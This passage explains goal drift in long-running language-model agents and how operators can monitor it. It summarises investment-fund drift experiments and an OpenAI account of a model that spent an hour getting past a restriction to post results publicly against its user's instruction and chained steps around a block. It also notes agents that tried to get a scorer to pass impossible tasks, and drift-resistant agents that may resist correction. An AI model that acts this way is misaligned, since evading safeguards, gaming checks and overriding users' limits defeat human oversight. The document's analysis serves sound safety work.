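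An average can also hide runs that go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not a law. It describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the agent's memory filling up. An operator therefore can't safely relax the checks just because the run has gone well so far.

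### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured drift directly in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. In their simulation, a language model managed an investment fund and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers chose the stocks so that it couldn't do both. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent read the news and bought or sold stocks.

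In one version, the agent faced pressure for 30 quarters to abandon its goal. For example, an agent told to cut emissions might receive an email from a pension fund complaining about low returns. None of the messages contained an instruction to change its goal.

In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached \$5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions. It had to notice for itself when the fund had reached that size, just as a robot collecting keys has to notice when it has the one it needs and stop. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

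The researchers used two scores for drift, each running from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Drift through action compares the agent's purchases with those of the same model without pressure or a temporary goal. If the model normally puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks and now puts in 60%, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures how much more of the wrong stock the agent still holds at the end because it failed to sell what it had bought for the temporary goal.

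| Model | Drift through action under pressure, with profit as the goal and a brief instruction | Behaviour after a temporary goal, with a more emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.9 | No drift through action in 240 runs, and very little through inaction |
| GPT-4o | above 0.9 | Substantial drift after long phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mostly through inaction when there was no added pressure |
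| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 quarters |

With emissions as the goal and the same brief instruction, the scores under pressure were lower, between 0.25 and 0.37. An instruction to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other one greatly reduced drift under pressure in every model. It was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had pursued a temporary goal for many quarters and then had to stop. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, so an operator who watches only new decisions could miss much of the drift.

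To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone doesn't explain it. When they filled the record with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

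The experiment used one environment, simple agents and unusually persistent pressure. Arike and colleagues advised against using it to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best model.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

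Each newer model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The instructions still included the original goal, but the record showed the weaker agent abandoning it. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

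A takeover after a long temporary goal was harder still, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Many of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Suppose an agent inherits a portfolio worth 40 quarterly budgets, all in the wrong stocks. If it invests every new budget correctly for ten quarters but sells nothing, 80% of the portfolio will still be in the wrong stocks, ignoring price changes.

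A model's tendency to put the operator's instructions first doesn't reliably predict how well it resists drift. Menon and colleagues measured this tendency by giving models one goal in the operator's instructions and the opposite goal in a user message. The two GPT-5 models followed the operator every time. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift.

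The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to order a queue of patients, most models recovered after taking over a drifting run. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they didn't test this. The study used only five or ten random seeds per experiment, and newer models have since appeared. It still gives operators good reason to inspect the record before one agent takes over from another, because an agent's strong result from a clean start is weak evidence of how it will perform after inheriting another agent's mistakes.

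### When resistance to drift is a problem

A robot that resists drifting from its goal is reliable if it has the right goal. If it learned in training to go through doors instead of to the intended room, the same resistance keeps it heading for doors throughout the run. Menon and colleagues warn that drift-resistant agents may also be harder to correct. They add that deceptive agents are less dangerous while agents still struggle to hold a goal for long.

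Drift is a poor safeguard, however. In the investment fund, agents drifted towards whichever goal their surroundings favoured, which may not be a better one. A more useful agent would ignore the pension fund's emails but accept a new goal from its operator.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the operator's instructions to cutting emissions and left the agent's own record in place. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably adopted the new goal, but the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently failed to. GPT-5.1 had also resisted drift in the other experiments, which shows that an agent can resist drift and still accept an authorised change. In both cases, though, the goal came from written instructions, and a goal acquired in training might be much harder to replace.

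### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods. Staff had been using the model internally, under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, a user asked the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model and to post the results only in the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results to a public website, and spent about an hour getting past a restriction that should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly.

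This is sub-goal substitution in which the obstacle was a safeguard. The model had also treated text it found during the task as more authoritative than its user. In another case, it got around a block through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and that training on this weakness kept them following instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

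All of this comes from the developer, OpenAI, which chose the cases and judged their severity itself. It gives no failure rates from before and after the changes. The replays didn't always reproduce the misbehaviour, so they are an imperfect test of the monitor. The reported failures are more convincing than the reported improvements, since a company has little reason to invent problems with its own model.

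Persistence is especially risky when a task can't be done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation, many of which had impossible tasks, switched to trying to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway.

### How often to check

Many agent systems make a plan at the start and check the result at the end. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow its plan, and that a final check may find a problem only after much wasted work. It argues for supervision during the run, which is difficult because agents drift through actions that seem plausible at the time.

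The best interval depends on the cost of a check. Suppose the robot leaves its goal with probability 0.001 at each step and stays off it until the next check, which always detects the problem and puts it right. Each check takes as long as five steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, the average costs are:

| Interval between checks | Time spent on checks | Steps spent off the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
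| 10 steps | 500 | 5 | 505 |
| 100 steps | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 250 steps | 20 | 116 | 136 |
| Only at the end | 5 | 368 | 373 |

Checking every 100 steps is best here. If the robot left its goal 100 times less often, checking every 1,000 steps would be enough. But the table treats every step off the goal as equally harmful. An agent that can delete files or send money needs a check before each such action, regardless of how often it is routinely checked.

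### A checking routine

The agent should record its current sub-goal and the reason for it whenever either changes. Suppose the robot's assignment is to reach the room within 30 steps, and the lock has jammed. Its log might look like this:

| Step | New sub-goal | Recorded reason | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fetch the key | It opens the door on the short route | Leads to the room |
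| 8 | Take the detour | The lock has failed three times | Leads to the room by step 25, within the limit |
| 12 | Fetch the spare key | It might be useful | Doesn't lead to the room, so the operator stops the robot |

The robot changes its sub-goal at step 8 but keeps its goal. At step 12 it changes its sub-goal again, and the new one no longer serves the assignment. Without the recorded reasons, the two changes could look alike.

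A recorded reason may be false, so the checker should also compare it with what the agent does. Arike and colleagues therefore based their scores on trades, although the goals the models stated at the end agreed well with their behaviour. The checker should also look for actions the agent should have taken but didn't, such as selling certain stocks.

At set intervals, the checker compares the agent's sub-goal with the original assignment rather than with the agent's latest summary of it. When a language-model agent's record gets too long, systems often compress it. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that this compression can silently delete standing rules and that keeping those rules outside the compressed text helps.

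It seems best to have a separate program or person check the agent. The agent's own record can mislead it, and in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, asking a model to check itself only partly solved the problem. A second model might also inherit drift from the agent's record, so it should receive the assignment separately and treat the record as material to judge, not as a conversation to continue. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

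The checker has to assess both whether the agent has permission for each action and what result the sequence of actions is leading to. These checks will sometimes stop harmless work. OpenAI says the first version of its monitor was deliberately cautious, and users can resume a run after a false alarm.

The operator should set budgets and stopping conditions before the run and keep them where the agent can't change them. These should limit time, money, and the number of attempts to get past the same obstacle. Three tries at a jammed lock are reasonable, but the agent should go back to its user the first time an access restriction blocks it.

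The conditions also have to cover a task that turns out to be impossible. If the key is missing and someone has walled off the detour, the robot should go back to its charging station and report that it can't reach the room. The operator should accept that report as a correct result, because an agent that can succeed only by claiming to have finished has a reason to look for a substitute for the real task.
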